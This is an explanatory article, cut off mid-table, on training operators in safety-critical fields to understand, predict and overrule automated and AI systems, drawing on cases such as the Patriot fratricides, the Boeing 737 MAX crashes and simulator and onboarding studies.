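# Training operators to interpret AI behaviour in safety-critical work

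## What operators need to understand about an AI system

Pilots, air traffic controllers, power grid operators, ships' officers and doctors increasingly supervise automated and AI systems that do part of their work. Training them to interpret AI behaviour means teaching them to understand what a system is doing, predict what it will do next, and recognise when to overrule it. This is part of human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Much of the evidence comes from classic automation, such as autopilots and process controllers, which follows rules that engineers wrote. Research on systems that learn their behaviour from data is more recent. For both kinds of system, the operator is the person who uses, supervises or can overrule it during safety-critical work.

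A 2005 flight illustrates the problem with classic automation. On 1 August, a Boeing 777 bound for Kuala Lumpur was climbing out of Perth on autopilot. At about 38,000 feet, the crew saw a low-airspeed advisory and a slip indicator deflected fully to the right, according to *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, Western Australia* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), 2007). The airspeed display then gave contradictory indications, and the nose pitched up. The crew disconnected the autopilot and stabilised the aircraft, which had meanwhile climbed above 41,000 feet, according to a US aviation directive quoted in *B777, anomalous flight behavior and partial Loss of Control, off Perth*. FlightGlobal reported that the flight data recorder showed the cause to be spurious acceleration values from a unit that measures the aircraft's speed and motion.

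The crew had to answer five questions within a short time:

- What is the system doing? It was raising the nose.
- Why? It was responding to false acceleration data.
- What will it do next? Left alone, it might go on pitching while the aircraft lost speed.
- Is it right? It was not.
- What should I do? Disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand.

The answers are easy to write down after such an event, but investigators found that the aircraft's documentation gave the crew no specific information or steps for assessing one.

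### Supervising, predicting and relying

Human factors researchers use the term supervisory control for work in which automation carries out a task while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when necessary. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes one form that railway operators are exploring. An AI system reschedules disrupted trains by itself, and supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as delay thresholds and priority rules.

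To supervise a system, an operator needs a mental model that explains and predicts its behaviour. In *Murphi busts an altitude*, a study of cockpit automation, Palmer (1999) describes users building this model from the expectations they form in training and at work. An automation surprise occurs when the system does not behave as they expect. Rushby, in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, turned this idea into a procedure. An analyst describes both the real system and the operator's mental model as a set of states, with the events that lead from one state to another. A program then searches for sequences of events after which the two descriptions disagree. Each disagreement marks a place where the design, the procedures or the training material may need to change.

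An operator's mental model can be wrong about something as ordinary as how to use the system. Ford's research in 2018–19 found that some drivers did not understand how to use certain features of the hands-free driving system it was developing, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*. Ford said it improved the dashboard graphics and alerts before release and has since found no sign of confusion.

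A mental model is knowledge that an operator brings to the shift, whereas situation awareness concerns the present moment. The standard definition, by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen in the near future. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition across 11 fields of work. A grid operator perceives that the current on a power line is rising, comprehends that the line is nearing its temperature limit, and projects that it will soon disconnect automatically. Projection matters because actions take time. Mussi and colleagues describe a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If a line will disconnect in twelve minutes and a remedy takes five, the operator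 has seven minutes to choose it.

Five more terms describe how people use a system's output. The examples involve a hypothetical grid operator whose AI assistant recommends ways to relieve overloaded lines.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate reliance | Following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong | The operator accepts a sound rerouting plan and rejects one that uses a line under repair |
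| Complacency | Checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant | After months without an error, the operator stops testing risky recommendations in the simulator |
| Automation bias | The tendency to let the system's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence | The operator reads the recommendation first and looks only for data that support it |
| Omission error | Missing a problem because the system did not announce it | A line overloads without an alert, and the operator overlooks the reading |
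| Commission error | Acting on a recommendation that is wrong | The operator carries out a switching action that overloads a neighbouring line |

Complacency about automation can be fatal. In March 2026, US accident investigators named drivers' overreliance on Ford's hands-free system as a factor in two fatal crashes in which neither the drivers nor the system braked (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). Automation bias affects the judgement even of people who do check the system. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, people tend to anchor on an AI system's recommendation and then gather information to agree or disagree with it. An operator who sees the system's answer first is therefore a less independent check than human oversight assumes. Too much suspicion is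 also a failure of appropriate reliance, because an operator who rejects sound advice loses whatever safety the system adds.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation*, a short paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), explains why supervision is harder than it looks. It discusses the process plants and flight decks of its time, so its argument concerns classic automation. Designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch the automation and take over when it fails. These remaining cases are rare and hard, and automation has removed the routine work in which operators used to practise.

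Manual skill decays without use, especially the sense of how far to move a control and when. An experienced process operator brings a plant to a new setting with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing around the target. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may also make the output swing, and will then struggle to tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or a clumsy correction. Knowledge fades too, because people readily recall only what they use often. Operators also lose track of the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might enter the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Operators who must respond to a sudden alarm don't have time to do this.

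Monitoring is also difficult. Earlier laboratory studies had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Keeping a written log is a weak remedy, since people can copy figures without taking them in. Automatic control can also mask a developing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control. And when a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can check its decisions in real time by repeating them. Bainbridge called this monitoring an "impossible task", since the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, yet the designers installed the computer because they considered human judgement inadequate.

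Bainbridge's paper argued from existing studies and contained no new experiment. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, cites experimental support for part of her argument. In work by Wickens and Kessel, operators detected system failures better while controlling a system by hand than while monitoring an automated one. Strauch, who had retired from the US accident investigation board, judged that the problems Bainbridge raised were still open.

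Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She also suspected that the automation of her day relied on skills its monitors had gained as manual operators, and that later generations would not have that experience.

### What learned AI systems add

Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) argues that Bainbridge's warnings still apply to AI and that AI brings new difficulties. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the safety consultancy Adelard for Britain's nuclear regulator, details the technical reasons. Four of them matter directly to an operator.

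A learned system's behaviour comes from data. Engineers of conventional software specify what it should do and can trace each requirement to a part of the design. Developers of a learned system state the task broadly, such as finding people in an image, and train a model on examples, which serve as the real specification. Adelard expects such a system to perform better on the kinds of input that were common in the examples, so an operator needs to know both the official operating limits and which conditions the data covered well. Gradual changes, such as a degrading sensor, can move the system away from those conditions. Rushby's comparison between a system and a mental model is also harder to apply, because nobody has a complete description of the learned system's behaviour.

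Most learned models are too complex for anyone to trace an output back to a cause, so operators who ask why a system behaved as it did may get no usable answer. In an interview in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, Endsley observes that even programmers may not know why the software behaves as it does, which leaves operators guessing.

Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but learned systems often fail in ways that look like success. A language model can produce fluent, plausible text that is wrong, and an image classifier can be consistently wrong because it relies on an irrelevant feature. Unfamiliar inputs make such errors more likely. Adelard adds that outputs may change abruptly between similar inputs, so a correct answer in one case is weak evidence that the system will handle a similar case correctly. Operators may also mistake a sound plan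 for a fault and intervene because its first steps look strange. Endsley argues that the more advanced a system is, the harder its biases are to recognise.

Updating a learned system can change its behaviour in cases unrelated to the reason for the update. Retraining a model to correct one error alters its responses to all inputs, and Adelard expects new errors to appear as old ones vanish. An operator's mental model may therefore become out of date overnight, without any visible change on the screen. With conventional software, by contrast, Adelard says engineers can show relatively easily that a correction has introduced no new fault. The difference is one of degree, because updates to conventional software can also introduce faults. After the Perth flight, the US regulator had airlines reinstall an older version of the unit's software.

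### What design can do, and what it leaves to training

A well-designed system can give operators some of the information they need directly. HFES distinguishes explanations from transparency. Explanations give the system's reasons, usually for something it has already done. Transparency means showing in real time the system's mode, its assessment of the situation, the reliability of its sensors and its confidence in its output. HFES cites studies in which each of these helped users. It also asks for timely alerts and for systems that revert to a safe state when they fail.

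Adelard is more sceptical about explanations. They help only if they are correct and the operator can understand them, and Adelard judges that current methods do not meet this condition, though simple models such as decision trees are easier to follow. It also warns against reading a confidence score as a probability. An operator who sees "92%" on a display must know what the number measures and whether it is still meaningful in a storm that the training data did not include. Someone must also decide when a doubt justifies the time a check would take, and be able to do the work if the system cannot. Displays do not teach these skills, and HFES accordingly asks developers to train operators in a system's capabilities, limitations and behaviour, and to renew the training at each software update. For military systems, *Responsible (use of) AI* (Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues, 2023) likewise recommends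 combining transparent interfaces and published summaries of each model's strengths and limits with user education and joint practice, in which people and AI systems develop a shared mental model.

Training can also become an excuse for poor design. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply Bainbridge's term to their own profession, arguing that its reliance on training, procedures, design and automation can enlarge the problems it is meant to reduce. Bainbridge had given the example of organisations that train operators to follow instructions and then count on them to supply intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover. HFES considers it wrong to hold users accountable for an AI system's performance when they often have little means of knowing its weaknesses, and would make developers liable.

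### Scenario-based training

In scenario-based training, people practise in realistic situations that trainers have designed to require specific skills, and then receive feedback. It differs from more common ways of preparing people for a new system in what the trainee has to do. For the grid operator's assistant, a manual lists its functions and limits, and a classroom lesson explains how it learned and where its data were sparse. A general AI literacy course teaches that learned systems can be confidently wrong, but doesn't cover this assistant or this grid. In a scenario, the operator works at a simulated console during a storm, and the assistant recommends a switching action based on a faulty measurement. The operator has to notice the problem, check it and decide what to do before time runs out. An instructor then reviews what happened with the operator.

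Operators still need the facts that manuals and lessons contain. Adelard's list of competences includes AI and data literacy as well as the ability to do the underlying task by hand or with conventional tools. Bainbridge objected to teaching theory alone. She argued that people who learn about a process in a classroom without suitable exercises will probably not understand much of it, and will not remember much because they have never had to retrieve the knowledge while doing the task.

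Bainbridge thought that simple pictures of a control panel could teach operators to recognise some faults, provided that the fault shows in a steady reading. To recognise faults that show as changes over time, operators need a simulator whose readings change, and to learn fast, accurate reactions they need one that closely reproduces the real controls. No simulator can present a fault that nobody has foreseen, but trainers can stage rare events that they know about and the trainee does not. Bainbridge recommended using these events to practise general strategies for solving problems from the information at hand, rather than a fixed response for each fault.

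## How training has failed operators of automated systems

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army trained the crews of its Patriot air defence system mainly in fixed drills, nearly the opposite of what Bainbridge had recommended. Patriot's radar detects and classifies objects in the sky, and its launchers fire interceptor missiles at hostile ones. During the invasion, US Patriot units destroyed nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements. The aircraft were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and three aircrew died.

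John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Army's human factors assessment of the two incidents. He had warned the Army about Patriot's automation in 1992, so he has a stake in the argument. The Army's board of inquiry also investigated, but its reports are classified, so this section takes the board's criticisms of training from Hawley's quotations. Patriot is classic automation, as are the aircraft and ship systems discussed below.

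### Patriot crews learned to trust the system

According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the Patriot missile system has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and more crowded airspace, where it can more easily mistake one object for another. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an engagement. The Army left the war confident in the system, despite anecdotal reports that it had nearly fired on friendly aircraft.

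Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified objects it detected. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's human factors work on the system, reports that this information did not reach operator training or written procedures. Crews continued to believe that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Their organisation's culture emphasised "trusting the system without question", a phrase Hawley quotes.

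In the Tornado incident, the Patriot system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew had less than ten seconds to decide, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence.

Commanders then had units put their launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone had taken a second look and returned a launcher to ready status. The F/A-18 incident happened under this arrangement, and Hawley reconstructs it as follows:

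1. Radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist.
2. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare for a shot.
3. The batteries under the director's command were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.
4. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

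The director either did not know that the order would cause a launch or forgot under pressure. Hawley's 2007 account instead describes the F/A-18 itself as misclassified. The difference matters for training. A crew that knows how to question a classification might recognise an aircraft that the system has labelled as a missile, but in the later account the crew also needed to know what an ordinary order would do in the current mode.

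The Army's board criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" over high-level judgement, and called the system "too lethal" for crews with such limited preparation. The board also recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not stopped the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unfair because he believed the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

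### Routine and adaptive expertise

Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, explain the board's criticism by distinguishing two kinds of expertise. Routine expertise is the ability to perform reliably when a situation is what it appears to be. Adaptive expertise is the ability to notice that a situation is not ordinary, stop following the routine and work out what to do. Drills build routine expertise, which crews need, but a crew that has only practised drills may not recognise when a drill no longer applies.

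The Army's entry-level certificate for Patriot crews tested routine expertise. People interviewed for *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) said that it amounted to a learner's permit. Part of the problem was how the Army set its standards. An examiner can check each step of setting up the equipment because the sequence is fixed. An air battle has no such sequence, and the right action depends on how the crew interprets the situation. Hawley and his colleagues warn that a trainee could meet the standard for every separate task and still have no idea how to fight the battle.

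Crews also had little time to develop judgement. Hawley and colleagues estimated that a US officer with no Patriot experience could qualify to control engagements in about eight months, and an enlisted operator in about nine. More than half of the enlisted course covered maintenance. An Israeli Patriot officer needed at least 31 months, and a US air traffic controller who handles aircraft between airports needed 28 to 40. The Israeli figure includes general training for officers and long periods of unit service, so the difference in relevant practice is smaller than it looks. Hawley and colleagues do not claim that either organisation has found the right length of training, and the comparison cannot show that more time would have prevented the shoot-downs.

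### The Boeing 737 MAX: a failure that did not match the drill

Patriot crews knew that their system had an automatic mode, but the first airline pilots to fly the Boeing 737 MAX did not know about the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the software that would cause two crashes. MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, a false reading from a single sensor activated MCAS repeatedly. The two crashes killed 346 people.

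Hollnagel and Dekker write that MCAS was meant to smooth out differences between the MAX and earlier 737s for certification. Boeing insisted that pilots moving from those earlier models needed no training, and many airlines implicitly agreed. Hollnagel and Dekker add that pilots and airlines never learned that the software existed, but this was true only before the Lion Air crash. Boeing and the US regulator then sent airlines written instructions, so airlines had a description of the failure by the time of the Ethiopian crash, but reading it did not give pilots practice in responding.

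Boeing's designers assumed that pilots would treat an unwanted MCAS activation as a runaway stabiliser, a fault in which the stabiliser moves without a command. 737 pilots learn to respond to this fault by using two switches to cut off the stabiliser's electric motor. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had checked this assumption in a simulator without simulating the sensor failure that could trigger MCAS. The test pilots therefore saw the nose-down movement but not the other effects of a false reading.

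The accident crews also had to deal with a stall warning that shook the control column and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, all triggered by the false reading. MCAS stopped when a pilot used the electric switches to raise the nose, then started again a few seconds later. A pilot who expected a runaway stabiliser to move continuously could easily miss the resemblance. Pilots had to recognise the fault before they could use the cut-off procedure, and they had not practised recognising it.

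### Seafarers and faults that the display conceals

Many ships now navigate by an electronic chart system, which shows the vessel's position and planned route and warns of hazards. In 2013, the tanker *Ovit* ran aground on a sandbank in the Dover Strait after an inexperienced officer plotted a route across it. The officer on watch took 19 minutes to realise that the ship was aground. British investigators found that the officers' training had not taught them enough to use the chart system effectively.

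*Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025) attributes many incidents with these systems to poor understanding and unfamiliarity, which it links to differences between designs. One of the 16 maritime professionals interviewed for Chan's doctoral thesis, *Transition towards autonomous shipping* (Newcastle University, 2024), similarly complained that manufacturers had introduced electronic charts without a common standard, so an officer who changed ships might need another course to do the same job.

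Chan also tested whether seafarers would notice when an autopilot went wrong. The experiments used a ship's bridge simulator and a conventional autopilot, not an AI system. An autopilot steers by a gyrocompass, which measures the direction the ship is pointing. Chan made the gyrocompass drift, so the autopilot gradually turned the ship while the main display still showed the correct heading. Participants could discover the fault from the magnetic compass, a second gyrocompass or the changing view outside. They also had paperwork to do, as officers often do on watch.

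Fifty people took part in the first simulator study, ranging from cadets to second officers. Each also faced a mechanical fault, in which the rudder was out of position. The results were very different:

| Participants who reacted | Rudder fault | Gyrocompass fault |
|---|---|---|
| Before the off-course alarm | 52% | 16% |
| By the end of the exercise | 90% | 30% |

Experience did not solve the problem, since half of the second and third officers missed the gyrocompass fault. But the comparison is weakened because the rudder fault may have been easier to notice, whether or not automation was involved. The alarm sounded 236 seconds after the rudder fault began, but not until 414 seconds after the gyrocompass fault began.

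Noticing the gyrocompass fault did not ensure that participants handled it safely. Those who reacted commonly switched to manual steering, corrected the course and then returned control to the autopilot, which would start to turn the ship again unless they had also changed to the other gyrocompass. Only six of the 50 participants followed the safest sequence of checks and actions to the end.

Chan's final study involved 60 seafarers, half of them qualified officers and half cadets or officer candidates with at least 12 months at sea. Before a 30-minute exercise, each person watched a five-minute video, either a behavioural one on situation awareness, automation bias and complacency or a technical one on the autopilot, electronic charts and radar. Twelve and a half minutes into the exercise, the gyrocompass began to drift, turning the ship by one degree a minute.

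Fifteen of the 30 people who had watched the behavioural video recognised the fault, compared with three of the 30 who had watched the technical one. Half of these 18 recognised it only after an alarm. Only three of the 60 diagnosed the fault correctly. Within each training group, the difference between qualified and unqualified participants was not statistically significant, although groups of 15 are too small to rule out a real difference.

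*Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* suggests that a short warning about complacency can make people more watchful, but it is much weaker evidence that a warning teaches them to find the cause of a fault. Nor does it show that operators need such warnings more than technical knowledge. The paper describes a technical video about how existing equipment might develop for use on autonomous ships, and the video's listed topics did not include how an autopilot fails or what happens when its compass is wrong. The behavioural video may also have led people to expect a fault, because they watched it shortly before the exercise.

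### Five recurring deficiencies

The errors in these cases are similar across industries. Strauch (2017), in *The Automation-by-Expertise-by-Training Interaction*, reviewed accident reports, regulators' studies and research on expertise, and found transport operators making identical errors with automation across 30 years. Strauch argues that automation, expertise and training have to be considered together. Automated systems offer more functions than operators need, often through interfaces that make the system's behaviour harder to follow. Operators therefore need more expertise than training programmes have the time and resources to provide. They have to acquire the rest at work, and many never do.

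This argument comes from a review, which did not measure experimentally how the three factors combine. It explains why a course can meet its own standard and still leave people unprepared, because whether training is adequate depends on how much expertise the particular system demands. Five deficiencies stand out across the cases.

Courses teach operating steps without explaining the logic of the system. A Patriot crew could know how to return a launcher to ready status without understanding what the system would then do in automatic mode. Hawley and Mares distinguish between knowing how to operate equipment and knowing how to use it to achieve a purpose. Operators without a good mental model of the system can manage while everything works, but often don't know what to do when something unexpected happens.

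Trainers describe failures that trainees never experience. After the Patriot incidents, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, asked for confusing training scenarios with unannounced events. Hawley and colleagues caution that copying past incidents into the simulator is not enough, because repetition makes an abnormal event routine and trainees may treat it as an isolated fault that someone has already fixed. Later experience supports this concern. The Army added events like those of 2003 to its training, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script.

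Predictable tests conceal gaps in operators' skills. Hawley and Mares advise that a training scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognise it and adapt their behaviour to it. Before 2003, Patriot evaluations concentrated on routine drills. Good results convinced crews and commanders that they were ready for combat, although the tests gave little evidence of how a crew would handle an ambiguous track.

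Operators do not practise overruling the system. Patriot's training and culture had rewarded fast reactions and trust in the system. The Army taught trainees how to query the system to confirm or reject its classification of a target only after the shoot-downs. To overrule the system, an operator has to find independent evidence, decide whether it is strong enough, act in time and know what the automation will do next. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever formal authority the crew has.

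Training does not keep up with changes in the system or its use. Over 25 years, Patriot crews went from controlling engagements to supervising them, but their training did not change to match. In 2005 and 2006, the Army trained a unit to test a major software update intended to correct problems seen in Iraq. The unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not reach their performance objectives. Hawley reports that fratricides were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. Army evaluators concluded that the new software required more of operators than the existing training standard prepared them for.

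Outdated training is harder to correct with learned AI systems, because retraining a system to change one behaviour can also change others. Trainers may have to test each new version themselves to find out which of their lessons are out of date.

### Does blaming training excuse bad design?

One could object that a list of training deficiencies starts in the wrong place. If an operator needs exceptional skill to prevent a system from killing people, the system may be at fault. Hollnagel and Dekker compare training to the bed of Procrustes, the robber in Greek legend who stretched his guests or cut off their legs to make them fit. Training can "shorten" people by restricting them to prescribed actions, or "stretch" them by adding the skills needed to work with a machine, but in both cases the machine stays unchanged.

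Patriot's history gives this objection considerable support. Many of the problems that appeared in Iraq had begun to appear in earlier tests. According to Hawley, people in the programme commonly dismissed them as isolated training issues that the Army could fix later, and most were never addressed. Calling them training issues allowed development to continue without changing the design or, in most cases, improving the training. The programme had also assumed that operators would compensate for Patriot's classification errors, but nobody had tested whether they could.

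Better design does not remove the need for training, and may even create new needs. After 2003, engineers gave Patriot a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent before the system fires. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley writes that his team was mildly surprised by how much further training such design work required. Each change altered how crews used the system, so they had to learn new procedures. Requiring consent also does little good if the operator cannot judge the target.

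The 737 MAX case supports the same conclusion. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, and the US regulator required pilots to train in a simulator. In their account of the crashes, Hollnagel and Dekker object that secrecy about MCAS denied pilots the chance to extend their abilities to handle a dangerous surprise. They do not reject all training. Their criticism is strongest where training replaces a design change or drills people into rigid compliance.

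An organisation may accept this reply and still not act on it. Hawley's team demonstrated a new form of Patriot training, based on repeated practice with expert coaching, with positive results. Units could then get more training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important. Its personnel system also kept moving operators to other posts before they became proficient.

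Anyone who proposes training to make up for a weakness in a system should therefore have to show that trained operators can detect the problem and correct it in the time available, with the information they will actually have. By 2017, Hawley doubted that people could always do this. He was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for a system as automated as Patriot, and thought it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise complex automation reliably.

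If trained operators cannot do the task, the remaining options are to redesign the system or restrict its use, but restrictions have drawbacks. After the F/A-18 incident, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The units shot down no more friendly aircraft during the invasion. But ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission, so the rule largely removed Patriot from combat. Hawley notes that, luckily, there were no more missiles to shoot down.

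## Teaching how an AI system decides and where it is weak

To foresee the launch that destroyed the F/A-18, the Patriot tactical director needed one rule: in automatic mode, returning a launcher to ready status lets the system fire. A mental model is good enough for safety-critical work if it supports predictions of this kind, and it can be much simpler than the system itself. Three kinds of knowledge help operators to predict a system. For the grid operator's AI assistant, they might include the following:

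- How the system decides. The assistant ranks remedies by how quickly they relieve the line, and ignores where maintenance crews are working.
- Where it does better or worse than the operator. It compares hundreds of switching plans in seconds, but handles storms less well than an experienced person.
- Where its use should stop. Its developers never tested it with more than two lines out of service.

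Familiarisation, which many AI researchers call onboarding, means teaching an operator about a particular system before they work with it. Trainers can do this with documents, practice or both.

### Reading about a system or practising with it

In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) compared documents with practice as ways of training people to work with an AI system in an aerial surveillance game. The 60 participants came from a university, and nearly all had played video games regularly. Their "AI teammate" followed rules written by people, so the results apply more directly to classic automation than to learned systems.

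Each participant flew one aircraft and the software agent flew another. Together they had four minutes to find out which targets on a map were hostile and identify the hostile targets' weapons. An aircraft could classify a target from a safe distance, but it had to fly into range and risk damage to identify a weapon. The agent's aircraft withstood damage better than the participant's, so participants could benefit from giving the agent the dangerous work. They could let the agent choose its own targets, set its priorities or steer it from point to point.

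Twenty people read a six-page document on the agent's route planning, decision rules, strengths and weaknesses. Another 20 flew a practice round with the agent in which their score did not count. The remaining 20 learned only that the agent would help and how to command it. All 60 then played four rounds.

Reading about the agent and practising with it both changed how people used it. Participants in these two groups ordered it to identify weapons more often than the third group did, mostly in the first two rounds. The third group moved towards the same strategy later, so familiarisation mainly helped people find it sooner. Those who had read about the agent steered it directly more than the others did and seldom let it act on its own. Those who had practised were the most willing to let it choose its own targets, especially early on.

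These differences in strategy had almost no effect on the average score:

| | Document | Practice round | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score per round | 1287 | 1295 | 1275 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 140 | 253 | 236 |
| Average quiz score (out of 3) | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.50 |
| Correct: one near target or a distant cluster? | 60% | 47% | 45% |
| Correct: does it detour on the way to an area? | 80% | 89% | 75% |
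| Correct: does it favour an area with six more targets? | 45% | 47% | 30% |

The quiz asked participants to predict the agent's behaviour in three situations. Scores did not differ significantly between groups, but with three questions and about 20 people in each group, only a large difference would have been statistically significant. One question depended on the rule that the agent favoured a quarter of the map only if it had at least seven more targets than any other, so a lead of six was not enough. Fewer than half of the document readers answered it correctly, although their document set out the decision rules. In interviews, most participants said that the formulas behind these rules were too complex to use while playing.

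Participants did value simpler information. Twenty-three mentioned how the agent planned its route and chose targets, which let them anticipate its actions. Thirteen mentioned its strengths and weaknesses, especially its resistance to damage, because knowing these helped them decide how to divide the work. Eight participants who read the document still needed one or two rounds before they could apply it.

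The document also made people cautious. Many readers only classified targets and left all the weapons to the agent. This earned about 1,300 points, 600 for the targets and 700 for an undamaged aircraft. A team could earn far more by finishing early, but the participant then had to take some risk too, because the agent could not identify every weapon in time by itself. Bowers and colleagues regard the readers' strategy as a fixation that kept them from high scores. In real surveillance, an employer might well prefer it. Many of the participants who took the risk lost more points through damage than they gained by finishing early. The readers' scores also varied less, although this difference was not statistically significant.

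Practice had a different benefit. Eight people in the practice group reported that the agent worked well when it chose its own targets, compared with two in the other groups combined. Six people in the other groups hesitated to use this mode because they did not understand it and would not experiment once points were at stake. But the practice group also reported more effort and frustration, and was more likely to describe what the agent did than how it worked.

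General knowledge of AI did not replace knowledge of this particular agent. Among participants who had read the document or practised, those with experience of AI or machine learning averaged 1.45 on the quiz, against 2.11 for the rest. In the group without familiarisation, experienced participants scored higher, at 1.69 against 1.14. These subgroups are small and the trend is weak. Bowers and colleagues suggest that experienced people applied expectations about such agents that did not fit this one. People without experience also had misconceptions, such as believing that every machine learning system keeps learning while in use. An instructor could find out what trainees already believe by asking them to predict the system's behaviour before explaining it.

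Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with structured practice and free exploration. This is a reasonable inference from the strengths of each method, but none of their groups received the combination.

### Why an overall accuracy figure misleads

An operator who has only a single accuracy figure for a system cannot tell how far to rely on the system in a particular case. Suppose the grid assistant makes 1,000 recommendations in a year, 900 in ordinary weather and 100 in storms. It is right 95% of the time in ordinary weather and 60% in storms. The operator, working alone, would be right 80% of the time in both.

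| What the operator does | Right in ordinary weather (of 900) | Right in storms (of 100) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the assistant | 855 | 60 | 915 |
| Always works without it | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Follows it except in storms | 855 | 80 | 935 |

The assistant's overall accuracy is 91.5%. An operator who knows only this figure has good reason to follow every recommendation, and will make 85 mistakes, 40 of them in storms. Knowing both figures can help the operator reduce the total to 65.

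The overall figure also depends on how many cases occur in storms. If half of the year's cases did, the same assistant would be right only 77.5% of the time, less often than the operator. Someone who started work in a calm season could see it succeed 95% of the time for months and would expect the same in the first storm.

A weakness in the system is not always a reason to overrule it. If the operator were right only half of the time in storms, the assistant, which is right 60% of the time, would still be the better choice, although a colleague's opinion or a more cautious way of running the grid might be better than both. Trainers therefore need accuracy figures for people as well as for the system.

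*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a learned system that checks the accuracy of sentences written by a language model. The system was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while the majority vote of human raters was right about 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the system was least confident, the human vote was right 71.3% of the time and the system 60.5%. The system's accuracy on the remaining sentences works out at about 92%. Using the human vote for those 280 sentences and the system's answer for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

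Human performance also changes. As the raters improved with practice, one kind of AI help stopped being useful, and kinds that steered them towards an answer became harmful. A lesson about when to rely on a system can therefore go out of date as the operator improves, even if the system stays the same.

### Telling operators about weaknesses

The most encouraging evidence for telling operators about an AI system's weaknesses comes from *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025). In two experiments, participants controlled a changing process with support from an AI-based aid, and some were told about a specific weakness that could lead the aid into error. The informed participants performed better, particularly when the aid erred. Knowing about the weakness did not reduce their trust once they had worked with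 the aid, contrary to the common worry that disclosure will put operators off a useful system.

These experiments tested disclosure under favourable conditions, because the researchers knew of a particular weakness and could describe where it mattered. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites the work to argue that guidance should be especially useful when people and AI excel at different kinds of case, as in the storm example. If both fail on the same cases, operators who know about the weakness can be more careful but have no better option.

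Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested how specific the information has to be. They asked 272 people recruited online to judge from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $80,000. The aid was a learned model that was right in 32 of the 40 cases, or 80%. Five groups received different amounts of help:

| Help received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
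| None | 78.0% |
| The model's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction, and a statement that the model is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Prediction, and the model's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, and the model's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

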